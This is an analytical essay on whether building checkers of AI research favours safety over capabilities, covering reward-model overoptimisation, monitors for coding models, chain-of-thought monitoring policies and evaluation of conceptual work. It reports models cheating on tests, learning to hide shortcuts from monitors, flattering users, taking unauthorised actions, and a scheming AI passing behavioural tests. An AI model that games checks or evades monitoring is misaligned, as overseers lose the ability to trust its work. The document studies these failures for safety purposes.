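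The team therefore added a behaviour monitor that reads the full record of an attempt and lowers the reward when it finds signs of a shortcut. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent looks through recent attempts for new kinds of cheating and adds them to the monitor's list. The table gives average results on three sets of programming tasks. The last row is the sum of the other two.

| | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
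|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests by cheating | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed the tests cleanly | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The same change reduced cheating, which is a safety gain, and raised clean repairs by 20 points, which is a capability gain. A builder could not have released one without the other. The total pass rate fell by almost 8 points, so a developer who looked only at the tests would have preferred the model that cheats.

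The paper's introduction credits the judge and the monitor together, but these figures compare training with and without the monitor, so they provide little evidence about the judge. In a separate experiment, training on judge-approved tasks improved results on two of the three sets and left the third about the same.

The gains are probably smaller than they look, for two reasons. The team trained the model against the same monitor that decides whether an attempt is clean, so any cheating the model learned to hide would count as clean. Also, an attempt that cheated counts as a failure even if the model could have made the repair honestly, so part of the 20-point gain may come from the model again using skills it already had. A second monitor, built separately and never used in training, would show how much of the improvement is real.

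The team's work on web pages included a more independent measure, human evaluation. A judge that only looked at code and screenshots led models to write longer and longer code, which raised their scores without making the pages better. A judge that operated each page in a browser, clicking buttons and filling in forms, avoided this problem and also produced higher test scores. When the team trained a model on attempts that the second judge had picked as the best of four, the model's human evaluation score rose from 78 to 84.

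Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, found that training on a checker's verdicts can undo damage from another kind of training. They first trained a 4-billion-parameter model to imitate correct counterexamples to false mathematical claims. The model learned to produce something that looked like a counterexample to any claim, and the share of true theorems it recognised as true fell from 27% to zero. They then used reinforcement learning, with a small program for each claim that tested whether a proposed counterexample worked. The share of true theorems the model recognised rose to 65%, and the share of false claims it could refute rose from 35% to 50%.

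That result came from rewarding only complete success. When Zouak and colleagues also gave partial credit, the model refuted just as many false claims but recognised only 34% of the true theorems. They blame the partial credit, which rewards failed answers that resemble a counterexample. Detailed rewards had worked far better than pass-or-fail ones for training a model to write verified programs, so a reward can improve a model's skill while harming its honesty, and a developer who measures only skill will miss that harm.

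Reusing a checker for training still has drawbacks. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to stop their models cheating, since customers want software that works, and they would build some of these checkers without help from safety researchers. A safety group can therefore take credit only for preventing cheating that would otherwise have continued.

### What acceptance is worth after training

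Reusing a checker's verdicts to train a model harms the people who need those verdicts as evidence. Suppose 1,000 pieces of research await review and half of them are good. A checker accepts 90% of the good work and 5% of the bad, so it passes 450 good pieces and 25 bad ones. A reader can be about 95% confident that an accepted piece is good.

Now suppose a developer trains the system that writes the research on this checker's verdicts, and the system learns to get 60% of its bad work accepted. If half of 1,000 pieces are still good, the checker passes 450 good ones and 300 bad ones, so a reader's confidence that an accepted piece is good should drop to 60%. The share of work that passes rises from 48% to 75%, which could be mistaken for an improvement in the work.

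The same calculation in odds shows what has changed:

odds after acceptance = odds before × (share of good work accepted / share of bad work accepted).

Before training, acceptance multiplied the odds by 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. Afterwards, it multiplies them by 0.90 / 0.60 = 1.5.

This example assumes that training taught the system only how to get bad work past the checker. Usually training also improves the work. For accepted work to be as reliable as before, the share of good work would have to rise from 50% to 92%, or odds of 12 to 1. The training would then have been worthwhile, but the checker would be nearly useless, because a reader who accepted everything without checking would be right 92% of the time. The pass rate rises whether the work improved or the system only learned to get bad work through, so the reader can't tell from the verdicts which happened.

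*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* favours making more use of checkers' verdicts in training. It argues that training on an imperfect measure of good behaviour can help produce good behaviour, but acknowledges that this also partly rewards misbehaviour the measure misses. The arithmetic supports the essay's position when the first effect is large, but gives no reason to assume that it will be.

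A developer who uses a pass-or-fail checker only to discard finished work avoids most of this problem. The system that wrote the work never adapts to the checker, so an accepted piece is still 95% likely to be good. Picking the highest-scoring of very many attempts is riskier, because it may be the one the checker overrated most.

### Scores that rise while quality falls

Researchers first measured this effect carefully with reward models, which learn from people's choices between pairs of answers and then score new answers as those people might. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao and colleagues (2022) needed far more judgements than people could supply, so they treated a large reward model's scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised a language model to score well on the smaller ones. As optimisation continued, the smaller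 models' scores kept rising, while the large model's scores rose, levelled off and then fell.

For best-of-n selection, the true gain followed a simple curve:

gain = d × (α − βd).

Here d measures how far the optimised answers are from what the language model would normally write (the square root of a standard measure called the KL divergence). The constant α describes how fast quality improves at the start, and β how fast the reward model's errors reduce that improvement. The gain is greatest at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Larger reward models allowed more optimisation before quality fell.

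The study varied the amount of training data but found no clear rule for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. If the reward model has learned from M comparisons and the developer allows a KL divergence of K, the largest possible true gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K).

This is because M comparisons can include at most 2M different answers and contain no information about any others. Even a perfect learner can do no better than pick the best of the answers compared, and the best of N random draws improves only with the square root of log N. In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter model supplied the true scores, and much smaller reward models learned from up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

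More data therefore helps very slowly. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M but raises the ceiling by only about 41%. The formula also suggests stopping once K is about as large as log M, because further optimisation gains nothing and risks the decline that Gao and colleagues found.

Evaluators trained on peer reviews or citations resemble these reward models. Some have only a few thousand training examples, so they may soon stop being useful for training other models. The rubric grader used to train Meta's research planner stopped being useful in much the same way. The formula does not apply to a proof checker such as Lean, which follows fixed rules instead of learning from comparisons.

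### Testing checkers before and after training

How quickly a checker becomes unreliable during training depends partly on how much bad work it accepts at the start, which a builder can measure beforehand. Software engineers look for faults by fuzzing, which means feeding a program many awkward inputs. Ray applies this to verifiers by generating many wrong answers and giving each to both the checker and a stricter reference version. Any answer that the checker accepts and the reference version rejects points to something to repair. In the maths checker, one extra requirement cut the false positive rate from 83% to 23%, and a further repair brought it to zero on the test cases.

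Ray also tried two existing open-source maths verifiers on 100 answers. One accepted 10 of the 60 answers that Ray counted as wrong, and the stricter one accepted none. Both accepted all 40 right answers, but the stricter verifier could not read 24 of the 100 answers, compared with 10 for the other. Ray warns that a strict checker may reject good work in an unfamiliar format. This matters a great deal to an honest researcher whose paper fails, but little to a developer filtering training data. Fuzzing therefore makes a checker more trustworthy and a better reward, but it can find only the kinds of wrong answer that someone thought to generate, and a model may find others during training.

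An audit after training can catch some of those. Zouak and colleagues needed one because a language model had written their checking programs. One of the authors took 177 answers from models at different stages of training and judged by hand whether each was a valid counterexample. The programs had accepted 101 of these answers, of which 99 were valid, and rejected 76, of which 74 were invalid. They were right 97.7% of the time, and the audit found no sign that the models had learned to game them.

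Only two of the 101 accepted answers were mistakes, which is encouraging because some of the models had trained on the programs' verdicts. But the sample is small, so the real share of mistakes could be as high as 7%. The models were also small, and the programs apply fixed rules to short mathematical expressions. An evaluator that reads a whole paper and forms an opinion gives a model many more ways to be persuasive without being right.

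A checker that passes an audit can still become unreliable later. *The Verification Horizon* argues that no fixed reward stays effective as a model improves, so developers have to keep rebuilding the checker. In simulated robotics, *RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that comparisons between rewards were unreliable until the learner had reached a certain level of skill. Testing a checker only on today's weaker models may therefore reveal little about how well it will work on stronger ones.

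### Keeping some checkers out of training

The practical answer is to have at least two checkers and use only one as a reward. In the example above, the checker used in training passed 450 good pieces and 300 bad ones. A second checker, never used in training and with the original error rates, would pass 405 of those good pieces and 15 of the bad ones, so 96% of the pieces that passed both would be good.

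This works only if the second checker makes different mistakes from the first. If half the bad work that gets past the first also gets past the second, 150 bad pieces are accepted and confidence is 73%. Two language models with similar instructions may well make the same mistakes, as the AI judges of maths answers did. An evaluator that reads the text would be better paired with a checker that reruns the experiment.

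Keeping a checker out of training means giving up whatever it would have added as a reward. If the Qwen team had kept its monitor out of training, it would have had a reliable measure of cheating, but its model would have cheated in more than a quarter of its attempts. Developers therefore have reason to want their best checker for both training and measurement. For someone worried about capability spillover, giving up the reward is an advantage, because a checker that nobody trains on adds nothing to r and its verdicts stay useful for safety research.

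Using a checker only for testing also takes money and patience when a model fails, because the developer has to change the training in some general way and try again. If one model in five passes, that means five training runs on average. Training on the failed cases is much cheaper, but it makes the test unreliable. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic researchers Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found that training directly on fictional ethical dilemmas like those in a test improved the score on that test but not on separate audits.

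A checker can lose value even if developers never train on it, because they know what it measures and keep the changes that pass. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, raises this doubt about Anthropic's safety case in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). A test kept out of training may also miss the problem. After its agents took unauthorised actions, Anthropic admitted that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

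The leading laboratories say they keep chain-of-thought monitoring out of training. This kind of monitoring checks the reasoning that many models write out before they answer for signs of cheating. In 2025 OpenAI recommended against strong optimisation pressure on the chain of thought, because a model that loses reward for stating a bad plan may learn to stop stating it. According to a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Anthropic has said it follows the same policy.

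Anthropic and OpenAI have both broken this rule by accident. Anthropic estimates that the reasoning leaked into reward calculations in at least 2.7% of training episodes for two of its 2026 models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Webull, a brokerage site that carries company news. New controls are meant to bring this below 0.1%. OpenAI found that some of its graders had also seen the reasoning. It checked for damage by measuring how easy the models were to monitor at different stages of training, and the score stayed fairly constant. It also repeated the training without the error for one model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and got the same result, but did not do this for the larger reasoning model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research calls these results moderately strong evidence that the accident did no important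 harm, but points out limits in both kinds of evidence.

Anthropic faced the choice again in summer 2026, when it stopped its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that it used the time to build a classifier that monitors for dangerous behaviour inside them, "modified to avoid incentivizing the model to evade this new monitoring". The company was evidently worried that the classifier would become less effective if models could learn from it, but it doesn't explain in the statement how the modification works or whether it succeeds.

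These policies cover monitors that a laboratory runs on its own models. The builder of a research checker has less control, because anyone who can download the checker can train on its verdicts. The builder can prevent this only by restricting the checker's use through a licence, limiting access to it, or keeping it private.

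## Does safety research gain more from better checking than capabilities research does?

A published checker can help train stronger models, so r in the inequality s > c + r is unlikely to be zero. Safety then benefits more than capabilities only if checking is so much scarcer in safety research than in capabilities research (premise 3) that s exceeds c by more than r. No one seems to have measured s or c for any research checker, so the argument rests mainly on how people in each field can tell whether their work is right.

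### How people could evaluate automated safety research

Carlsmith distinguishes output-focused from process-focused evaluation. Suppose a reader wants to know whether a string theory textbook by some professors is accurate. Output-focused evaluation examines the book itself, while process-focused evaluation examines how it came about, for example how much the professors know and whether they were trying to get it right. Most real evaluation mixes the two.

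Safety researchers usually have good reason to think a colleague's argument is honest. This is harder to establish for an AI system, because its training may have taught it sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) or reward hacking. Its arguments therefore need closer inspection than a colleague's. Reproducibility pipelines, claim evaluators and consistency checks all help with this because they examine outputs.

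Researchers can also divide a hard question into small ones that people or AI systems can answer, or have AI systems debate it. Carlsmith is unsure how much these methods can check. A huge team of average crowd workers probably couldn't judge new research in string theory, however finely someone divided the task. When people can't check the output, they have to study the process that produced it. They can test how an AI system behaves on tasks they can check, look for evidence that it behaves the same way on tasks they can't, and examine its internal workings.

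Much safety research doesn't need any of this. Researchers can count how often a model cheats, flatters or misreports its own reasoning, and try to reduce that number. The ten alignment failures that Anthropic's automated researchers fixed seem to have been measurable in this way. Carlsmith considers such empirical work about as hard to evaluate as physics, biology or some capabilities research. He is cautiously optimistic that, without major conceptual advances, it could produce AI that does alignment research as well as top human experts.

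Premise 3 is therefore much more plausible for conceptual work than for safety research as a whole. Conceptual work includes descriptions of how AI could go wrong, overall strategies, and arguments that a system is safe to deploy. Alignment researchers disagree about which existing work is any good, so anyone building a checker for it would have no agreed set of right answers for training or testing.

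Capabilities researchers have evaluation problems too. Models already cheat on the sort of coding task that is central to their work. An AI asked for a plan to build more powerful AI might flatter its developers' mistaken theories, and the plan would then fail. Developers also have to choose experiments and interpret the results, which takes more than watching a score. These problems slow the capability feedback loop. Carlsmith finds it comforting that capabilities researchers share them, because companies have strong commercial reasons to solve them and safety researchers could use the solutions. But this counts against premise 3, because if companies would pay well for a checker, their capabilities teams probably need it.

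Carlsmith cautions against taking too much comfort, both because the stakes are higher in alignment and because good methods for evaluating science in general may arrive only when AI progress is already too fast for safety researchers to make much use of them.

### Convincing but wrong work

In *LLMs for Alignment Research*, Demski reports that language models were more helpful for programming than for alignment theory, which combines mathematics and philosophy, even though both tasks turn an informal idea into a formal one. When a model wrote bad code, Demski could keep pointing out problems until the code worked. On alignment theory, the model mostly agreed with whatever Demski said and summarised it, and when it tried to reason it was usually wrong.

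One natural explanation is that anybody can test a program by running it, but there is no such test for a theory of alignment. Demski also suggests that models had less training data on the theory and that it may be harder. The comparison is weak evidence because it is one person's impression, mostly of versions of Claude that are now very old. Demski adds that models help beginners more than experts, so the difference may partly reflect that Demski is a better safety researcher than programmer.

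*Anti-Slop Interventions?* goes further and suggests that convincing but wrong AI work, or "slop", could be a main route to catastrophe. In a scenario from the alignment researcher John Wentworth, a company builds AI that can greatly speed up research. Its safety staff ask it how to align a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, and get a solution that looks right. They can't test the solution on a real superintelligence without risking everyone's life. The company adopts it, lets the AI improve itself, and discovers the flaw too late or not at all.

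A commenter asked why this AI wouldn't give equally bad advice about improving itself, in which case the company would never get a superintelligence. Demski replied that the company would catch bad advice about self-improvement sooner than the other kind. It can quickly test whether a change makes a model better today, throw out the changes that fail, and train the AI to suggest more of those that succeed. But nobody can quickly test what a change will do over several years, so the dangerous ideas are those that seem to work at first. Demski had watched a software developer call an AI coding tool magical after a few simple examples, then grow steadily less impressed over the next few hours. With better tools, the disappointment might take months or years.

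This gives premise 3 a firmer basis than a simple contrast between safety and capabilities, which Demski deliberately avoids. Checking is scarce for claims about long-term effects. These include many safety claims and some capabilities claims, such as the claim that a new training method will still work with a hundred times the computing power.

The same commenter doubted that slop would make much difference. They argued that an AI that honestly said it could not solve alignment would leave people just as unprepared as one that gave a false solution, and somebody would build superintelligence anyway. Demski conceded that the argument depends on an honest "I don't know" being much better than a false solution. Demski also agreed that sharing almost any useful advance with the leading companies is a bad idea if they are so confident that they would ignore a warning from their own AI.

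The same condition applies to safety checkers. Finding a serious flaw in the case for deploying a new model helps only if someone with the power to delay the deployment acts on the finding. A capabilities team has good reason to act on a finding that saves it money. The value of s therefore depends partly on how companies make decisions, which a better checker can't change.

In mathematics, the problem Demski described has become easier to manage. In early 2025, models' proofs often assumed what they were supposed to prove, and each new model's errors took longer to find. A colleague predicted that Demski would soon need a team of mathematicians to find them. Demski disagreed, because one can ask the model for a computer-checkable proof and count it as a failure if the model can't supply one. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how well this can work. Such checking should help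 with the mathematical part of alignment theory, although Lean cannot determine whether a formal definition of, say, deception covers everything people ought to worry about.

### Is careful reasoning also what dangerous AI lacks?

Demski proposes improving the AI itself. One example Demski imagines is a method that ensures a model applies what it knows in every relevant context, instead of knowing a fact in one conversation and apparently forgetting it in the next. In one version of the story, the inventors keep the method secret, and two years later a model persuades everyone to adopt inadequate safety measures. In the other, they publish it and AI progresses faster, but the later model assesses safety proposals realistically.

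A commenter on *Anti-Slop Interventions?* argues that reducing slop would bring danger closer just as fast as it helped safety. In the commenter's view, the main ability today's AI lacks for dangerous superintelligence is forming a coherent and correct understanding of any complex subject. Gaining that ability would greatly reduce an AI's slop, and an AI that produced much less slop would be well on its way to having it. The Qwen team's result fits this objection, since the monitor that cut cheating also raised the model's rate of honest success.

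JargonBot, another tool mentioned in the thread, has a better balance of safety benefit to capability risk. It explains technical terms on LessWrong, which helps safety researchers a little and does practically nothing to bring dangerous AI closer. But it is a very modest tool, and nobody in the discussion offers an example that is both powerful and as harmless.

Someone defending Demski's argument answered that an AI might become extremely good at the few subjects that safety research needs without becoming good at everything. It might be enough for the AI to propose many new mathematical concepts and for a human researcher to pick out the useful ones. Demski instead accepted that the work would speed up capabilities, but rejected judging it by how much safety gains on capabilities. Companies are racing ahead anyway, and Demski would rather they did it with an AI that makes fewer mistakes.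 Demski compares this to giving magic shoes to a reckless teenager who is likely to run off a cliff sooner or later. The shoes would make the teenager faster, but also more observant and wiser. Someone who mainly wants the teenager to reach adulthood might hand them over, even though they could make the accident happen sooner.

The objection is weaker against a separate checking tool than against a model that reasons better. A pipeline that reruns an experiment does not give any AI a deeper understanding of the subject unless a developer trains on its verdicts. But a model that can judge any argument in any field needs broad understanding, so the objection is much stronger against a general evaluator of research than against a tool that compares two numbers.

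*Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* argues more broadly that safety and capabilities research share bottlenecks. AI systems judge poorly what is true, handle messy conceptual questions badly, and are unreliable when there is no known answer to check against. Progress on any of these would probably help capabilities researchers too. The post also warns that improving one skill tends to improve others. For example, training models on logic problems improved their results on unrelated mathematics. Telling models to think step by step, which looked like a harmless way to get better answers, helped inspire today's reasoning models.

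The post also points out a tension in how some people defend this work. They say that companies have neglected conceptual reasoning and that it would be fairly easy to improve. They also say spillover would be small because companies have already found all the easy improvements to capabilities. These claims are hard to reconcile if conceptual reasoning is itself an important capability.

Greenblatt and Stastny accept some general speed-up because they care most about the order in which abilities arrive. An AI would need to be broadly aligned, good at AI research and good at messy conceptual questions to take over safety research. They think it is safer to hand over this work while models are less capable, so they want these skills to arrive early, with as little general speed-up as possible.

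The post replies that trust is likely to be a bigger obstacle than skill. Models already flatter people and behave dishonestly, and developers don't know how to prevent this reliably. Conceptual skill will probably come with more capable models anyway, so direct work on alignment offers at least as much benefit with less risk. Its author is unsure of this, and would be more open to the idea after seeing a method that improved a narrow skill and had no wider use.

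This reply partly supports building checkers. If trust is the main obstacle, a tool that shows how often an AI's research holds up addresses that obstacle more directly than training the AI to reason better. But a good record on checkable work doesn't guarantee that the AI will behave well on work nobody can check.

### What limits capabilities research?

The best available evidence on how well the AI field checks its own research comes from *Autonomous Research Agents*, an audit of 24 published, working systems that automate parts of research, most of them in AI and machine learning. Developers had released the code for 83% of the systems, but had released the random seeds or run records needed to reproduce a result for only 38%. Only 38% of the systems had any reported method for checking that their findings were new.

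Nine of the systems ran in a closed loop, using their own checks to decide what to do next without human help. In seven, the check was a mechanical rerun, and in another, only the developers vouched for the check. Only the ninth had outside validation, and it predates language-model agents. The survey concludes that verifying these systems' claims is now the harder problem, and safety researchers say much the same about their own field.

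These numbers cover only what developers have published, and a company may have much better checks in private. Two people reading the same papers also agreed less often about novelty checks than about whether the code was public. Even so, the audit makes it hard to argue that capabilities researchers already have all the checking they need.

Capabilities researchers do have excellent checks for some tasks. The same survey finds that the clearest successes of AI in research paired a generator with an automatic test. For example, Google DeepMind's FunSearch ran every program a language model proposed and kept only those that did well, which led to new mathematical results. A team needs little help from a research checker to tell whether a program runs faster or a model scores higher. It needs more help to find out whether an improvement is real, whether it will last at a larger scale, and why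 it happened. Safety researchers have the same questions about their experiments.

Differences in scale could make c large even if a checker rarely finds anything. If a tool catches a bug that would have spoiled a $10 million training run, it saves the capabilities team weeks of computing time. The same bug in a safety experiment on a small model might waste an afternoon.

### Three days for one

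A commenter on *Anti-Slop Interventions?* who defended Demski's argument suggested that a good project might bring safety-relevant abilities three days closer for every day it brought dangerous ones closer. The critic estimated a ratio of one to one. To see why the ratio matters, suppose that without any new tool, AI that is very useful for safety research arrives on day 900 and dangerous AI on day 1,000. Governments finish negotiating an agreement on how to control dangerous AI on day 980. Each tool in the table brings dangerous AI 30 days closer.

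| | Useful AI arrives | Dangerous AI arrives | Days to use it for safety | Agreement ready in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new tool | Day 900 | Day 1,000 | 100 | Yes |
| Three days for one | Day 810 | Day 970 | 160 | No |
| One for one | Day 870 | Day 970 | 100 | No |

The one-for-one tool has no benefit, because safety researchers still have 100 days with useful AI and everyone has 30 fewer days for work that AI can't speed up. The three-for-one tool adds 60 days of AI-assisted research, but it means losing the agreement. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the AI can do in 60 days and how badly the world needs the agreement.

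Some theoretical research is like the negotiations, because each idea has to build on the one before and adding researchers can't speed that up. AI that thinks much faster than people might, so theory takes less calendar time than diplomacy. It still takes some, because the theory may need to make progress before an AI is good enough to help.

The critic also questioned whether useful AI can pull ahead of dangerous AI at all. If careful reasoning is the last major ingredient, superintelligence follows after about the same interval whether that reasoning arrives tomorrow or in 20 years. An early arrival would lengthen the interval only if something else, most obviously a shortage of computing power, were holding superintelligence back now but would not be later. If dangerous AI needs far more chips than exist today, researchers would have time to use the early reasoning before those chips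 are available. The critic thinks there is already more than enough computing power, but acknowledges that plenty of people disagree. Anyone who accepts the three-for-one estimate for a general improvement in reasoning has to take a position on whether such a bottleneck exists.

So far the timetable assumes that nobody else would have built the tool. Suppose it makes both kinds of research 5% faster. Over 1,000 days, it would bring each forward by about 50 days. If a laboratory would have released the same tool 60 days later, the builder is responsible only for those 60 days, or

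0.05 × 60 = 3 days

of extra progress on each side. The harm has almost vanished, but so has any benefit. That is why the critic's advice was to leave such advances to capabilities researchers and find something else to do.

The ratio itself changes if the laboratory would have kept its version private. Its capabilities team would then have waited 60 days for the tool, but outside safety researchers might have waited 360. Publishing it now gives the laboratory 3 days of progress and the outside researchers

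0.05 × 360 = 18 days.

A tool that speeds up safety and capabilities research equally has still benefited safety six times as much. This is probably the best argument for publishing a checker that large companies are about to build for themselves.

The result depends on who else lacks the tool. Safety staff inside the laboratory gain only 3 days, because they would have had the private version anyway. Smaller capabilities developers without their own version gain the full 18 days. If the published tool is better than the laboratory's, it would also keep helping the laboratory after day 60.

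### Checks may be hardest to build where safety needs them

Premise 3 is about how much checking safety research needs, but s depends on how much checking a tool can supply. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth traces much of a long disagreement with Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, to whether solutions are generally easy to verify. If they are, people can give AI hard problems and check its solutions. Wentworth doubts that this works in general.

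*Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* contains Wentworth's best-known counterexample to the idea that checking is easier than producing. It is easy to write a computer program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a single word, but no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop. Wentworth thinks people expect checking to be easier because they have in mind NP, a class of problems that computer scientists define, roughly, as those whose solutions are easy to check.

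A commenter answered that people who delegate work don't need a procedure that works for every possible program. They only need to check the one they receive, and if they can't tell whether it halts, they can send it back and ask for a clearer one. The commenter compared this to ordering a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A pile of 6.000001 inches is very hard to judge, but the customer can ask for a taller one.

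Producers can also make checking easier by showing how they got their answer. For example, anyone can multiply two prime numbers, but someone who sees only the product must factor it to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors, which is practically impossible for very large numbers. If the producer supplies the factors, the check is easy. So the halting example shows only that checking may depend on what the producer provides, not that checking is hopeless.

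This works less well if the producer is trying to deceive. Another commenter in the same discussion argues that a hostile producer will look for work that fools both the checker and the person deciding whether to send it back. The commenter adds that everyday examples of easy checking tolerate many misses, and that hardly anyone would feel competent to review a paper if overlooking an error carried the death penalty. The first commenter replied that nobody would feel competent to write one either, and that people can often confirm a flaw they would never have found. The first commenter had found that laypeople could recognise the tricks in a contest for innocent-looking but malicious code fairly quickly once somebody pointed them out. An AI that finds and explains flaws could therefore be very useful, even to people who can't judge the whole work.

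A third participant pointed out that confirming a particular flaw exists is much easier than confirming that there are none. People can therefore fix every flaw a checker reports and still not know whether the work is sound.

The flaws a checker misses matter more for safety research than for capabilities research because the two fields often make different kinds of claim. A capabilities claim is usually about an average, for example that a new model scores three points higher, and a few unnoticed failures hardly change it. A safety claim may be that something never happens, such as a model sabotaging the training of its successor. A checker that finds 95% of flaws gives a capabilities team nearly everything it needs. The same checker makes the safety claim more credible, but a single missed flaw could still make that claim false.

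An example with invented numbers shows how this can cancel out safety's greater need for checking. Suppose safety researchers spend 40% of their time checking work, capabilities researchers spend 20%, and a tool halves the time that checking takes. A 100-day safety project then takes 80 days, so safety research is 25% faster. A 100-day capabilities project takes 90 days, so capabilities research is about 11% faster. That leaves a good margin for r. Now suppose half of the safety researchers' checking concerns conceptual arguments that the tool can't judge. The tool saves them 10 days instead of 20, so safety research is also only about 11% faster. Safety researchers still spend twice as much of their time checking, but s and c are equal, and any positive r puts capabilities ahead.

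Most current checkers work best on experiments with released code and measurable results, which both fields produce. There is little evidence that they work on conceptual arguments, which only safety research depends on heavily.

Carlsmith sees a way to close the gap gradually. Automated researchers could first run many experiments on evaluation itself, such as testing which forms of AI debate lead people to correct conclusions, and greatly expand research into models' internal workings. People could check this work by experiment and then use the improved methods on conceptual questions. But experiments on debate need questions with known answers, and few exist in philosophy or in forecasts of the distant future. A method that works on physics problems may not work on an argument about whether to deploy a new kind of AI.

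The plan is also more fragile if the AI is scheming, or deliberately misleading people to gain power. Such an AI could pass every behavioural test, so evidence about the process would be worth much less and people would have to rely more on checks of its output. Those checks are strongest for experiments and formal proofs, so Carlsmith is more hopeful about getting sound empirical research from a possible schemer than sound conceptual research.

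## Which checking tools spill over least, and can reuse be prevented?

Checkers vary widely in how useful they are for training models and in how much of their benefit goes to safety. A builder can't change how capabilities researchers work, but can choose which checker to build and how much of it to release.

### Verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes verifier's law, which states that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei lists five properties of a task that make training easier.

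1. Objective truth: everyone agrees which solutions are good.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: a developer can check many solutions at once.
4. Low noise: the verdict closely follows the real quality of the solution.
5. Graded scores: the checker can rank many solutions to the same problem, instead of only passing or failing them.

The more of these properties a checker has, the better it works as a reward. Wei treats being able to verify solutions as equivalent to being able to build a reinforcement learning environment, which is close to the opposite of premise 2.

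Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved them. This is weak support because, as Wei acknowledges, a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. So there are few hard-to-verify benchmarks for comparison. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute support the law better. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, a larger computing budget helped agents most when they could verify their own work, for example by running code. On HealthBench, the set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within the standard budget. But these tests measured what finished models could do, not how easily models learn.

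A checker can lack some of these properties and still be useful for training. For example, Meta used rubrics to train a model to write research plans that experts preferred, even though researchers rarely agree on which plan is best for a study.

Wei also explains that preparation can make a task easier to verify. Anyone can mark answers to a competition problem with an answer key, or check a program once somebody has written thorough tests. So the most valuable part of a checker may be its answer key or tests, and a builder who publishes only the marking software may give away much less.

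### Five tools compared

Verifier's law concerns how well a checker works as a reward, which affects r in the inequality s > c + r. A checker's value to safety also depends on whether what it checks is specific to safety, because a tool that capabilities researchers have no use for adds little to c. It depends too on whether people act on the verdict, since s stays near zero if they ignore it.

The table lists scores for five tools, from 0 (absent) to 2 (strong). The author inferred these scores from evidence on similar tools and did not measure them.

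| Tool | Objective truth | Speed | Scale | Low noise | Graded scores | Specific to safety | People act on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-led audit of one paper | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Pipeline that reproduces machine-learning papers | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Reviewer model with downloadable weights | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Consistency check without known answers | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
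| Evaluator of claims about a model's safety | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The human-led audit would work very badly as a training reward. Experts may spend days on one paper, and a training run needs verdicts on thousands of attempts. Experts usually agree about errors in arithmetic but not about choices of method, so the audit scores 1 for objective truth. The two high scores on the right depend on the auditors picking an important safety paper and publishing evidence that its authors have to answer. An auditor can direct all of this work towards safety, which the builder of a public tool can't do.

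The reproduction pipeline probably has the largest spillover of the five. Its results can be checked against the published number, and the distance between them gives a graded score. Its runs are slow, and agents often claim successes that a separate grader rejects. Slow runs make training expensive, but the Faraday experiment showed that they don't prevent it. Capabilities researchers can also use the pipeline on their own experiments, so c is high too.

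A reviewer model is fast and cheap to run, and it scores every paper. The scores are noisy, though, because a paper can earn a high one by sounding good. Readers also have little reason to act on a score without evidence they can check. Once the weights are public, the builder can't withdraw them or limit how many papers someone scores. The extra spillover may still be modest, because a developer can already ask a general-purpose model to review papers.

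The consistency check scores 8 out of 10 on Wei's properties, more than any other tool here, but it would be a poor reward on its own because a forecaster that always answers 50% can pass. The table therefore has no totals, since speed can't make up for accepting a lot of bad work. The check is fairly safe to publish, but it helps safety only modestly. The main reason for caution is that a related reward, agreement between a model's repeated answers, has improved models' reasoning.

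An evaluator of safety claims might read a developer's report and judge whether the evidence supports a statement such as "this model does not sabotage research". Experts have no settled standard for such evidence, so the evaluator's verdicts would be a noisy reward and of little use to capabilities teams. But a model trained on those verdicts might learn to write persuasive safety claims. The evaluator could therefore cause little capability spillover and still need more protection from reuse than any other tool in the table. People may act on its verdicts, but only if the developer is willing to delay a release.

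Based on these scores, a builder who wants to favour safety should begin with audits of important safety papers and evaluators of safety claims. However, audits are slow, and evaluators of safety claims are the least proven of the five tools. The pipeline is the best tested, but it is the hardest to justify if the goal is to limit spillover.

### Tools that accept a stronger model

These scores can go out of date when users replace the model inside a tool with a better one. For example, the pipeline's noise should fall as agents improve.

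*VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker built to work with different models. It checks long office tasks, such as writing a report or completing a spreadsheet, using the same model that did the work. A user who switches to a stronger model therefore also gets a stronger checker.

The model makes ten attempts at a task. A "disagreement resolver" looks for claims where the attempts differ and checks them against the source files. A "consensus challenger" looks for mistakes that all the attempts share. The model then reviews both sets of findings, picks the best attempt and corrects it.

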